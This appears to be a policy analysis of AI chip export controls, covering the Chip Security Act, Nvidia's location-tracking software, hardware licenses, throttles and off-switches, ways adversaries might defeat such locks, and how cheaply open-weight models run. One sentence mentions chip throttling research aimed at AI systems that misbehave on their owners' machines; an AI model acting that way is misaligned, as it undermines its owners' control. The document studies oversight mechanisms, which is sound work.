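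On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding three chip measures to the package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the Chip Security Act was one of them and that Scott's approval was the last one needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed. The text of the package, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed five days later.

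News coverage of the text has concentrated on sales. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a Russian state news report, describes a rule that would cap shipments of certain chips to China and Macau at half of what US customers receive. It also describes a provision that would require the Commerce Department to refuse all licenses for the most advanced chips to companies based in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The report doesn't mention location checks, so it doesn't show whether the Chip Security Act survived the final negotiations. The package was still a bill on December 9, and the act's location requirement was not yet law.

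### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has begun tracking chips without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets data center operators monitor their chips' performance, power use and temperature across many sites. The software can also indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but wouldn't say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). At first, operators had to opt in, which a smuggler would have no reason to do, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

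Nvidia changed that policy in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring program to become official partners. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes the company as saying it aims to help "combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date.

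The tool combines readings from the servers with reply times and covers more than 100,000 data center chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is far more than a laboratory trial would cover, but only a small part of the world's stock.

Nvidia can enforce the requirement because its chips are scarce. A cloud company that wants next year's chips has a strong reason to account for this year's, even without a court or treaty to compel it. A front company that intends to buy once and disappear has little reason to comply, and someone who already holds chips smuggled years ago has none. The requirement also covers only neoclouds, so it does not apply to an army or a private firm that buys servers for its own use.

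### The user behind a known location

Even a perfect location check wouldn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server. An American firm might be using it to serve customers in the region, or a middleman linked to China might be using it, together with other chips, to train a model. The chip would pass the check in either case. The article also argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale. That claim looks too strong now that Nvidia's software covers 100,000 chips, and checking whether chips are in restricted countries doesn't require real-time tracking. The article's point about users still holds, because more accurate distance measurements wouldn't identify them.

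A military research institute that can't import chips may still be able to rent them and use them remotely, without the chips ever moving. The November 2026 rule on remote access addresses part of this problem, but officials need customer records as well as chip locations to apply it. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report by The Information that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates any chips to them. This check would fail if a name on the list were false.

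A chip's location reveals little about what it is used for. A chip in an approved data center will take the same time to reply to a landmark server whether it is translating letters or choosing targets. In most criminal use, the chip's location isn't suspicious. For example, a fraud gang in Europe may rent chips in Europe that are where their export papers say they should be. The act covers only advanced categories, which may well exclude gaming computers and drones' onboard computers.

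Location checks are most useful against a foreign army or a large company that needs many advanced chips on its own territory, but too many chips could still get through. If smugglers did move 450,000 chips in two years, and location checks had stopped nine out of ten, the remaining 45,000 would still be enough to train a large model and far more than enough to run one. The same reduction would set back a country trying to supply AI to its whole economy. It would have much less effect on an army with one high-priority project, because the army could claim the chips first.

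Someone also has to act on the results. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the Bureau of Industry and Security has extremely limited resources, and smuggled chips pass through many companies and countries. Location checks would help the bureau decide which companies to investigate first, and a seller whose chips keep turning up in the wrong place could lose its supply. But US officials can't retrieve a chip from a Chinese or Russian military data center, and its new owner can keep using it unless the chip also has a mechanism that stops it from working.

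## Chips that stop working without a license

An operating license is a signed, expiring permission without which an AI chip slows down or stops. Unlike location checks, licensing could end the use of a chip that has already reached the wrong country. The authority that issues the licenses, such as the chipmaker or a government agency, could do this by not renewing the chip's license, without having to find the chip or send it a command.

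Engineers call this design a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. A command to switch off would be much weaker, because the chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes license expiry as the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch.

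### Licenses, meters and throttles

CNAS outlined an operating license for AI chips in January 2024. Every high-performance data center chip would contain a hardened security module. The module would check that the chip's firmware is genuine and up to date and, where the rules require a license, that the chip has a current one issued for that chip. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating. The firmware check would force owners to install fixes for newly found flaws. The licensing authority could refuse to renew a license if, for example, it learned that the owner had acquired the chip in violation of export rules.

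Researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, described a version called offline licensing, in which the chip itself checks a license for a set amount of work. O'Gara and colleagues explain that the scheme also needs a meter and a throttle. The meter counts the chip's work, which it could measure in clock cycles, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory. The throttle limits the chip when the count reaches the licensed amount. Each license carries a signature, a running number and the identity number of one chip, so an owner can't forge it, use it twice or share it among several chips.

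Ansari reports that under RAND's scheme, a chip with an expired license drops to 1 percent of its computing performance, so a one-day job would take 100 days. That would make a stolen chip useless for most purposes, but a large stock of lapsed chips would still be somewhat useful. The 8,000 chips that reportedly went to Russia through an Indian company would, in theory, match the combined performance of about 80 licensed chips. That could be enough to run one or two copies of a large model, although very slow chips can't simply be pooled to work like fast ones.

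Parts of these designs already exist in ordinary products. Many personal computers check the signature on their firmware and won't start if the signature is wrong. Intel also sold licenses, through a service called Intel On Demand, that unlocked extra functions in server processors, and RAND pointed to the service as a commercial precedent. That precedent is now less encouraging because, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*, Intel's latest server processors lack the feature, and the company archived the software project behind it in November 2025. The service showed that a manufacturer can license functions inside a chip, but even Intel's paying customers, who had every reason to stay on good terms with the company, didn't like the idea.

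### What a thief gets from a licensed chip

Suppose a license covers 30 days of work at full speed, and the chip has done 12 days' worth when thieves take it. The meter keeps its count in memory that survives a loss of power, so the thieves have 18 days of full-speed work left. If they run the chip at half its capacity, the allowance lasts 36 days, because the license limits work, not time. Once the allowance is used up, the chip slows to 1 percent of full speed. If they run it at full speed from the start, they get the equivalent of about 21.5 full-speed days in the first year, which is 6 percent of what an unlocked chip would do.

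How useful a stolen or captured chip is depends heavily on what happens to its allowance when it loses power. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design in which the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. Thieves who unplugged such a chip and carried it off could not use it without a new license, but soldiers who captured a data center and kept the power on could still use the rest of the current allowance.

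A shorter license gives thieves less time to use a stolen chip, but it makes honest customers more dependent on prompt renewal. Petrie suggests licenses that last some days, so that lawful work can continue through a network failure while someone restores the connection or delivers the licenses another way.

Each of these designs also requires the authority to find out that something is wrong. A company whose chips are stolen will report the theft, but a front company that bought chips for someone else won't report handing them over. The authority will probably keep renewing the licenses for those chips until a location check or a customer record gives it a reason to stop.

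### Thousands of locks on one chip

A single security module is also a single point of failure. Petrie proposes to avoid this by scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Every block controls a simple but necessary part of the chip's normal work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and every block needs its own permission:

1. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner normally passes on to the licensing authority.
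2. The authority signs the number with a secret key and sends back the result. This is the license.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation that the block permits takes one off the allowance. At zero, the block halts its part of the chip's work, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

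A public key can verify signatures but can't create them, so this kind of block contains no secret worth stealing. The random number makes each license useless for any later request. Petrie calculates that after 36 trillion licenses, the chance of a new number matching an old one is about 1 in 10^25. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use roughly that many licenses in five years if each block used two a day.

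An attacker normally has to succeed only once to break into a computer system. Petrie's design is meant to require many successes, because someone who wanted to run the chip without a license would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them. Petrie would also mix several kinds of block on the same chip, including some that use no cryptography, so that one mathematical discovery couldn't defeat them all.

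The blocks would take up very little room. Petrie estimates that each needs about 40,000 transistors, and an Nvidia H100 has 80 billion:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5 percent of the chip

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough. The circuit that checks signatures would alone use about 36,000, and makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protecting against physical tampering takes extra space and power. However, even blocks four times as large would occupy only 2 percent of the chip, so space is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

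Issuing the licenses would take more work than fitting the blocks. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would have a billion blocks, so if each license lasted a day, the authority would have to produce about 11,600 signatures a second. O'Gara and colleagues say that operation across hundreds of thousands of chips still needs research.

Petrie's work is a circuit-level design, not a manufactured chip. Petrie earlier proposed a version that would use security features already in some chips and be installed as a firmware update. That version would be much quicker to introduce, but Petrie concedes that it could be vulnerable to a sophisticated physical attack.

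### A second processor that watches the first

Petrie and colleagues wrote the FlexHEG proposal (short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee") for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. They would instead seal each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through this processor, whose design would be open for anyone to examine.

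Besides checking whether a license has expired, the guarantee processor could add up the computation used to train a model, confirm that the chip belongs to a small cluster, or verify that a trusted landmark server is nearby. Depending on the rules in its firmware, it could report these facts or block work that breaks a limit. It could also encrypt a model so that only approved devices could run it.

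Owners would have to install a signed firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months, or the guarantee processor would stop the AI chip. A chip stolen the day after an update could work for almost three months, but only under the rules it already had. The authority could shorten the interval if theft became more of a worry.

If the enclosure detects tampering, it wipes the secret keys inside and could also permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

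According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the guarantee processor would need to be fast enough to perform the checks, have a secure source of random numbers, and withstand physical attack even if someone gets through the enclosure. It would also need a reliable clock, because a rule that takes effect on a certain date won't work if the chip has the wrong date.

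*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) reported that work had begun on a proof of concept of the proposal, made from off-the-shelf parts. Each unit was to cost less than $5,000, mostly for the AI processor. The builders didn't intend it to meet the proposal's full security requirements, and in April 2026 Ansari still placed FlexHEG among the ideas that need research and development. Ansari also points out that nobody has published an estimate of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through a second processor.

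Petrie and colleagues would let a chip fall back on a basic set of permitted uses when its license or rules expire, so that the authority couldn't make it useless to its owner. One option is to allow any work on a sufficiently small cluster. They argue that limits on small-scale work are largely futile because bad actors can practically always find some unrestricted computing power. That's a good reason to exempt universities and small businesses, but the exemption would also let a gang or a military unit with a few chips keep working after its license lapsed.

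The guarantee processor, like the software that classifies cloud workloads, couldn't detect what a computation is for. Petrie and colleagues point out that a search for weaknesses in a computer system can look the same whether the aim is to repair or exploit them.

### Limits on linking chips

Another kind of control would leave each chip running but restrict the fast links to other chips that large-scale training depends on. According to Ansari, the US Bureau of Industry and Security once asked for comments on limiting these links to less than 1 gigabyte per second outside an approved group, or pod. Even at 1 gigabyte per second, a terabyte of data would take nearly 17 minutes to transfer. RAND described a similar mechanism called the "fixed set". The hardware would check whether the chip at the other end belongs to the approved set and, if it doesn't, allow only a slow connection.

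Nvidia's chips already have very fast links within a pod, but no chip limits the speed of links outside the pod for policy reasons. Ansari rates such limits as speculative when built into the chip, but feasible in the near term when imposed on a data center's external network. No published analysis shows what speed limit would prevent the training of a leading model without hindering scientific computing. New methods of training across distant sites may also make slow links less of an obstacle.

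A link limit could hinder an army that wanted to train its own large model, provided it had no other chips. It would do little to stop the army from using a finished model, which can run inside a single pod.

### Readiness, and the chips already sold

Ansari rated 20 hardware controls in April 2026, using the more cautious rating where published sources disagreed. Some controls have more than one rating because they have an easy version and a difficult version.

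| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Suspending cloud customers, export controls, on-site inspections |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Software location checks, chip registries, limits on a data center's external network |
| Requires research and development | Technically plausible, but no working prototype | Off-switches in the chip, hardware-enforced licenses, counting operations on the chip, FlexHEG |
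| Speculative | No clear route to a working system | Link limits in the chip, training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval |

None of the licensing designs is in the top two rows, and other researchers have been harsher. Ansari quotes Sastry and colleagues, who called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative".

CNAS estimates that developing such controls would take 18 months to four years, and expects protection against tampering to be the hardest part. If chip companies started in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. The new chips would take about four more years to spread, so the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

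Chips already sold would mostly stay outside the system, because nobody can add security blocks to a finished chip. CNAS suggests delivering an early form of the license by firmware update, starting with exports to places where diversion is likely. This might work for new shipments and for companies that depend on the manufacturer for support and future supplies. But an army or a smuggler whose chips already work without a license has no reason to install an update that would require one.

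O'Gara and colleagues warn that the number of chips without such controls grows with every year of delay, and they especially value methods that could work on existing hardware. A chip that can run today's open-weight models will still be able to run them in 2034 if it hasn't worn out, although old chips become less important as faster ones arrive.

Chipmakers would also need a reason to build the controls. CNAS (2024) later proposed that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and promise not to apply new export restrictions to chips that have them. Manufacturers would then gain customers abroad in return for the extra cost. The House version of the Chip Security Act would not create a legal requirement, since under its own terms it may not be read as requiring a kill switch.

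#### Slowing a chip down in simulation

Recent technical work has looked for ways to slow chips rather than stop them completely. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, used detailed simulations of an Nvidia A100 to test ways to slow AI work by restricting the chip's memory system. They chose four controls that adapt circuits already familiar to chip designers. At the strongest setting, performance fell by as much as 80 percent. The extra circuits would take up negligible space, and the simulated chip settled at its new speed in well under a thousandth of a second.

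The controls can also slow one stage of a language model's work more than another. The model first processes the user's whole request, then produces its answer piece by piece. When Ma and Forzani cut the chip's shared cache, a fast memory close to the processing units, to an eighth of its capacity, the request stage slowed sharply and the answer stage barely changed. Making the same cache eight times slower to respond mainly slowed the answer stage.

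This is useful evidence that a throttle could be cheap and precise, but it comes only from simulation. It doesn't show that the throttle would withstand tampering by a hostile user, because Ma and Forzani assume that nobody can alter the chip. Their main concern was AI systems that misbehave on their owners' machines. An 80 percent cut would also be a fairly mild restriction on an army or a gang. Five throttled chips could roughly replace one normal chip for work that can be divided among them, and a user with no deadline could wait longer.

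### When the adversary owns the chip

A lock on an AI chip has to work against the person who possesses the chip, whereas chip security has mostly protected owners and users from outsiders. The protections on Nvidia's H100, for example, mainly keep one cloud customer's work safe from others. According to the RAND findings that Ansari cites, they don't protect the chip's own operation from physical attack.

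Ideally the lock would be tamper-proof, so that interference fails, but O'Gara and colleagues note that a perfect guarantee may not be achievable. CNAS thinks a tamper-evident lock, on which interference leaves traces for an inspector to find, is the more realistic next step and could be enough where occasional inspections are possible.

Stronger protection would also cause problems for honest users. O'Gara and colleagues warn that sealed enclosures could interfere with cooling and keep technicians from repairing faulty parts. False alarms would be a nuisance in large clusters even if they were rare for any one chip. If one chip in 10,000 gave a false alarm each month, a cluster of 100,000 would have ten a month, and the owner would lose ten working chips each time if the enclosures reacted by permanently disabling them.

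#### Companies, gangs and states

Ansari sorts adversaries into commercial actors, well-funded groups outside government, and states. Commercial actors want to avoid license fees or reporting duties, and would mostly look for weaknesses in software and procedures. Signed firmware and careful design can already counter much of this. Companies also have contracts, assets and managers that courts can reach, so the risk of discovery does much to deter them.

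A well-funded criminal group or clandestine company, based somewhere with weak policing, could tamper with the hardware itself to remove the lock. Ansari expects such groups to do this selectively, not on an industrial scale. If so, the lock only has to cost more to remove than the chip is worth to the group.

Suppose unlocking one chip took $40,000 of expert labor, and a similar chip rented for $2 an hour. The same money would pay for 20,000 hours of rented use, or more than two years, so a gang would have no reason to steal locked chips. It could still run AI on a rented chip or one that never needed a license. Raising the cost of unlocking can protect chips from thieves, but whether it also limits crime depends on how easily criminals can get other hardware.

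States have specialized laboratories that can study and alter a chip. Ansari argues that even they couldn't sensibly do this by hand to thousands of chips, which is why spreading the lock over many blocks is attractive. A state poses a greater danger if it interferes during design or manufacture, because it could then weaken every chip in a production run before any are sold. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) reviews ways to detect such interference, concludes that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends several layers of checks.

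The difficulty of unlocking many chips is a weaker safeguard against military use than against a secret project to train a leading model. Petrie's main security goal is to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, which is sensible if the concern is such a project. But a state laboratory could supply an important military program by unlocking only 100 chips, and the lock would still have met Petrie's goal.

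Tamper-evidence works best against a state that exposure would hurt, as under the nuclear inspections to which Ansari compares it. CNAS calls the hardest setting "openly adversarial", which O'Gara and colleagues define as one where attackers will spend heavily and don't care who finds out. An army at war using smuggled chips fits that description. Only a chip that stops working would make a difference to such an army, and that requires the higher standard of protection that CNAS expects to take longest.

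### The switch as a target

Critics of hardware locks object that a built-in switch gives attackers a target. A thief who obtained the authority's signing keys could issue unlimited licenses. If an enemy destroyed every copy of the keys, no one could renew a license, and lawful chips would stop working along with smuggled ones. Opponents include Nvidia, which publicly rejects kill switches.

The Clipper chip is a precedent. The US National Security Agency designed it to encrypt telephone calls, and the Clinton administration promoted it in 1993. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authorization could combine the halves to listen to a call. The encryption method was secret, so independent experts couldn't examine it freely. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw that would have let users keep the encryption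 while blocking the government's access. Privacy groups and technology companies opposed the chip, few customers wanted it, and the government had abandoned it by 1996.

Clipper therefore failed in the market as well as against the people it was supposed to control. The market failure may be less likely to recur with AI chips, because telephone users could choose other encryption, whereas a company that needs thousands of advanced AI chips has only a few suppliers. That could change if a producer in China or elsewhere offered comparable chips without a lock.

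Defenders of licensing reply that an operating license isn't a back door. CNAS argues that licensing requires no secret monitoring. A license lets its issuer withhold permission for a chip to run, but it doesn't let anyone read the owner's data. The 2024 FlexHEG report proposes publishing the whole design so that independent experts could look for flaws like the one Blaze found. It also rules out secret reporting by the chip and suggests that the system could work in a data center with no outside connection.

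This answers the charge of spying better than the charge of sabotage, because an attacker can shut down a bank's computers without reading what is on them. Petrie would keep backup keys in several places, use different keys for different batches of chips, and require several independent parties to cooperate to sign a license. These measures would make theft or loss of the keys less likely and limit the damage, but they can't remove the danger entirely.

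Some of the other safeguards would weaken the control. A license that lasts for weeks would keep a hospital's chips working during a failure at the licensing authority, but it would also let a thief use stolen chips for weeks. Allowing some basic uses without a license would protect a small company whose license lapsed by mistake, but a gang that stole the company's chips could also use them to run a trained model.

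## Copied models and how little hardware they need

Data center checks and chip locks can limit harmful use only if the user needs hardware subject to them. Training a leading model almost certainly requires such hardware, but running a finished one may not. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it.

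Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments should prevent the training of models that could cause a catastrophe, because containing a finished one would mean controlling every small cluster able to run it. Deleting the model might not reassure a state's rivals, since the state may have no way to prove that it destroyed every copy.

### Why running a model takes so few chips

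A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Two rules of thumb give the number of arithmetic operations:

training ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens in the training data

answering ≈ 2 × weights used per token × tokens read and written

Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights per token and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which would occupy about 7,200 H100s for 90 days at the speed that Heim and colleagues assumed. An exchange of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 operations, so training takes as many operations as 60 billion such exchanges. The developer needs thousands of chips to finish training in a reasonable time, but a user who wants one answer at a time doesn't need that many.

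For that user, the main constraint is memory. The machine has to hold all the weights in fast memory to work at a useful speed, and their size is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often store each weight in 16 bits. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits, called quantization, saves memory but makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 8 bits, a trillion weights take 1 terabyte (TB). An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB, just enough to hold those weights. At 4 bits, 30 billion weights take 15 GB, which fits on a graphics card made for video games.

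The largest open-weight models are bigger than either example. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. A Chinese news report, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), gives the file size as about 5.6 TB at 16 bits and still about 1.4 TB at 4 bits, which practically rules out a single consumer card. The model uses only about 104 billion weights for each token, which reduces the computation but not the memory needed.

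| Weights | Bits per weight | Size | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 4 | 15 GB | One gaming card with 32 GB |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1 TB | One server with eight H200s |
| 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.4 TB | Two such servers |
| 2.8 trillion | 16 | 5.6 TB | Five such servers |

Two servers of this kind draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as 16 households, so an inspector who searches for data centers by their power use is unlikely to notice the servers. If smugglers got 45,000 H200s past location checks, those chips could run about 2,800 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

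Small models need somewhat more memory than the table suggests. Epoch AI allows slightly more than 4 bits per weight, plus about 7 GB for the text the model is working on and 2 GB for other software. On those assumptions, a model with 30 billion weights takes about 25 GB. That is slightly more than the 24 GB on Nvidia's older RTX 4090 gaming card, but it fits in the 32 GB on the RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 when Epoch AI made the estimate in August 2025.

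Software, as well as memory, can limit how fast a home computer runs a model. *Silicon Showdown* (2026) tested models with 1 to 80 billion weights on high-end consumer machines and found that the older RTX 4090 began answering more than twice as fast as the RTX 5090, possibly because software makers hadn't yet adapted their programs to the newer card. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* also found severe software bottlenecks. These problems slow a local model, but they are temporary and don't give anyone a way to control its use.

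### Binding a model to approved machines

A developer can try to tie the model itself to particular machines. The usual proposal combines encryption with a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a processor:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the customer.
2. The customer's machine sends back an attestation of its identity and software.
3. If the machine is on the approved list, the developer sends the decryption key to the protected part of the processor.
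4. The machine decrypts the weights there and runs the model, while the operator never sees them in readable form.

A thief who copies the file can't use it without the key, and the developer can cut off a customer by withholding the key the next time the model starts. But the scheme depends on the machine's protection, which on the H100 is weak against physical attack and doesn't cover a model that needs sixteen chips.

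Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, looked for cheaper locks that don't depend on special security hardware. Their "soft" locks let a model run on unapproved machines but make it slow or inaccurate there. One version uses pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero. Certain chips have circuits that run pruned models faster, and others don't. The developer trains the model to minimize this total:

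error at the approved level of pruning + λ × (ε − error at an unapproved level)²

Training makes the model accurate at the approved level and pushes its error at the other level toward ε, which is set high on purpose. The weight λ sets how much the second goal counts. Someone whose chip can't speed up the approved version has to run it slowly or use the other version, which gives bad answers.

"Hard" locks are meant to stop a model from working at all on other machines. They scramble the weights using a fingerprint of the approved hardware, and the approved machine measures that fingerprint to unscramble the weights as it runs. Clifford and colleagues tried several fingerprints, including the number of clock cycles a chip takes to do a long series of additions. That number was the same on an RTX 3090 gaming card and an RTX A6000 workstation card, which share a chip design, so it would tie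 a model to a family of chips rather than to one machine. The researchers rate another lock, based on tiny manufacturing differences in a chip's memory, as infeasible to reverse-engineer for someone who has the scrambled file but not the chip.

All of these locks depend on the thief not having the approved hardware. Clifford and colleagues state that none of them provides security on its own, and a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access could get around them. They suggest using the locks alongside encryption and trusted execution environments. A lock might stop an employee from selling a copy of a company's model, but it is much weaker if an enemy captures a drone that contains both the model and the hardware it is locked to.

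Binding a model to hardware also doesn't stop the same machine from running other models, including one that somebody downloaded before its developer locked it. Published weights are already stored unencrypted on computers that the developer doesn't control. Releasing an encrypted version later would inconvenience honest users and leave every old copy working. To stop those copies, governments would need chips that run only approved models, and would have to install or monitor them even in small clusters, which Barnett expects to be prohibitively difficult.

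A developer has more influence over a model before publishing its weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch, reports that Moonshot AI removed cybersecurity material from parts of the model's training so that it could release the weights. The model's score on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws fell modestly, from 90.5 percent to 81.0 percent, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further.

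### How far open models trail closed ones

The spread of open-weight models would matter less if they were many years behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding the first day that a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best open model from an American company, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

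The gap keeps growing until someone releases a better open model. It was only 64 days when Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between open models and the best that exist is probably larger.

Epoch AI, using its own index, found that open models have been an average of four months behind closed ones since January 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier tested GLM-5.2, the model's predecessor, and found a gap of four to seven months, narrower than the six to ten months it had measured for older open models. AISI's American counterpart,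 CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models.

Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind closed ones on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even unintentionally. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that open models keep pace on key benchmarks but can't match the best closed models as agents that work reliably in varied situations. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), written by physicists, puts the usual estimate of the lag at six months to a year and likewise describes open models as less useful in practice for general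 theoretical work.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are uneven. It scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On ProgramBench, which requires a model to rebuild whole programs, it scored 31.5 percent against 65.0 percent for a leading commercial model. A single figure such as "three months behind" is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would serve a particular harmful use. An open model may summarize stolen documents as well as a commercial one but be much worse at carrying out a long and complicated operation.

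#### Models on one gaming card

In the latest measured estimate, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card lagged behind the best models of any size by an average of 6 to 12 months, depending on the benchmark. It warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to specific tests.

Epoch AI's comparison is more than a year old, and nobody seems to have repeated it for the 2026 models. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months, or late 2027, and called the estimate conservative. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026 on its cybersecurity tests. If Osman is right about the date, a gaming card would be about two years behind the closed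 frontier in cybersecurity, rather than one.

A small model can also be useful without matching the most capable models. *OpenJarvis* (2026) describes software for running personal assistants on the user's own devices, and its local versions matched or beat cloud models on four of eight benchmarks. Once the weights are on the device, the assistant can work without sending requests to a provider, so a provider can't stop it by suspending an account.

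### Why limits on compute weaken over time

Better algorithms reduce the amount of computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this amount falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. After two years, the same result would take about 11,000 chips at the slower rate and 28 at the faster one. An installation of 11,000 chips would still be large and conspicuous, while 28 chips would fit in four servers.

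Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers count. A newer model can reach an old score with less training if it does more computation each time it answers. An estimate based on training alone would count the whole reduction in training as a gain in efficiency, although the user now has to supply some of that computation.

Either rate would cause trouble for a fixed legal threshold. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ansari notes that the act allows officials to change this number but contains no automatic formula for doing so, and cites a proposal to raise it to 10^26. Raising the threshold makes sense if the law is meant to cover only the leading models, which use more computation each year. If the law is meant to restrict a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall, and it will eventually cover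 universities and small companies. Barnett thinks compute-based controls would probably become infeasible if one consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Using models is getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 to $40 in two years. Better algorithms, better hardware and economic forces all contributed to the fall, so it isn't separate from the first gain and the two shouldn't be multiplied.

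#### Training across distant sites

Large-scale training normally takes place in one data center because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Distributed training divides the work among several sites that exchange results less often. If a model has a trillion weights and each update takes 2 bytes per weight, one full exchange is 2 TB, which takes about 33 minutes over a link that carries 1 GB per second. That is far too long to wait after every training step if a step takes 10 seconds. If the sites exchanged results only once every 500 steps, they would compute for 83 minutes between exchanges, and the link would slow training much less.

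If a large model were divided among small sites, inspectors would have to look for many ordinary clusters instead of one enormous one. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their permitted size. Either would make dividing a model harder, but a lower size limit would bring more lawful owners under inspection. Internet providers could also look for suspicious data traffic, although a competent adversary might hide it.

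However, dividing the work doesn't reduce the total number of chips needed, and it usually wastes some of their time. It doesn't help a group that needs 10,000 chips and can't get them. Dividing the work mainly helps someone who already has enough hardware and wants to avoid attention, such as a government with many scattered facilities.

#### More computation for each answer

Many recent models can improve an answer by working on it for longer, which researchers call inference scaling. A user can get better results from a published model this way without training anything. According to Epoch AI, reasoning models' outputs were growing fivefold a year in average length, compared with 2.2-fold for other models, and some reasoning models averaged 20,000 tokens.

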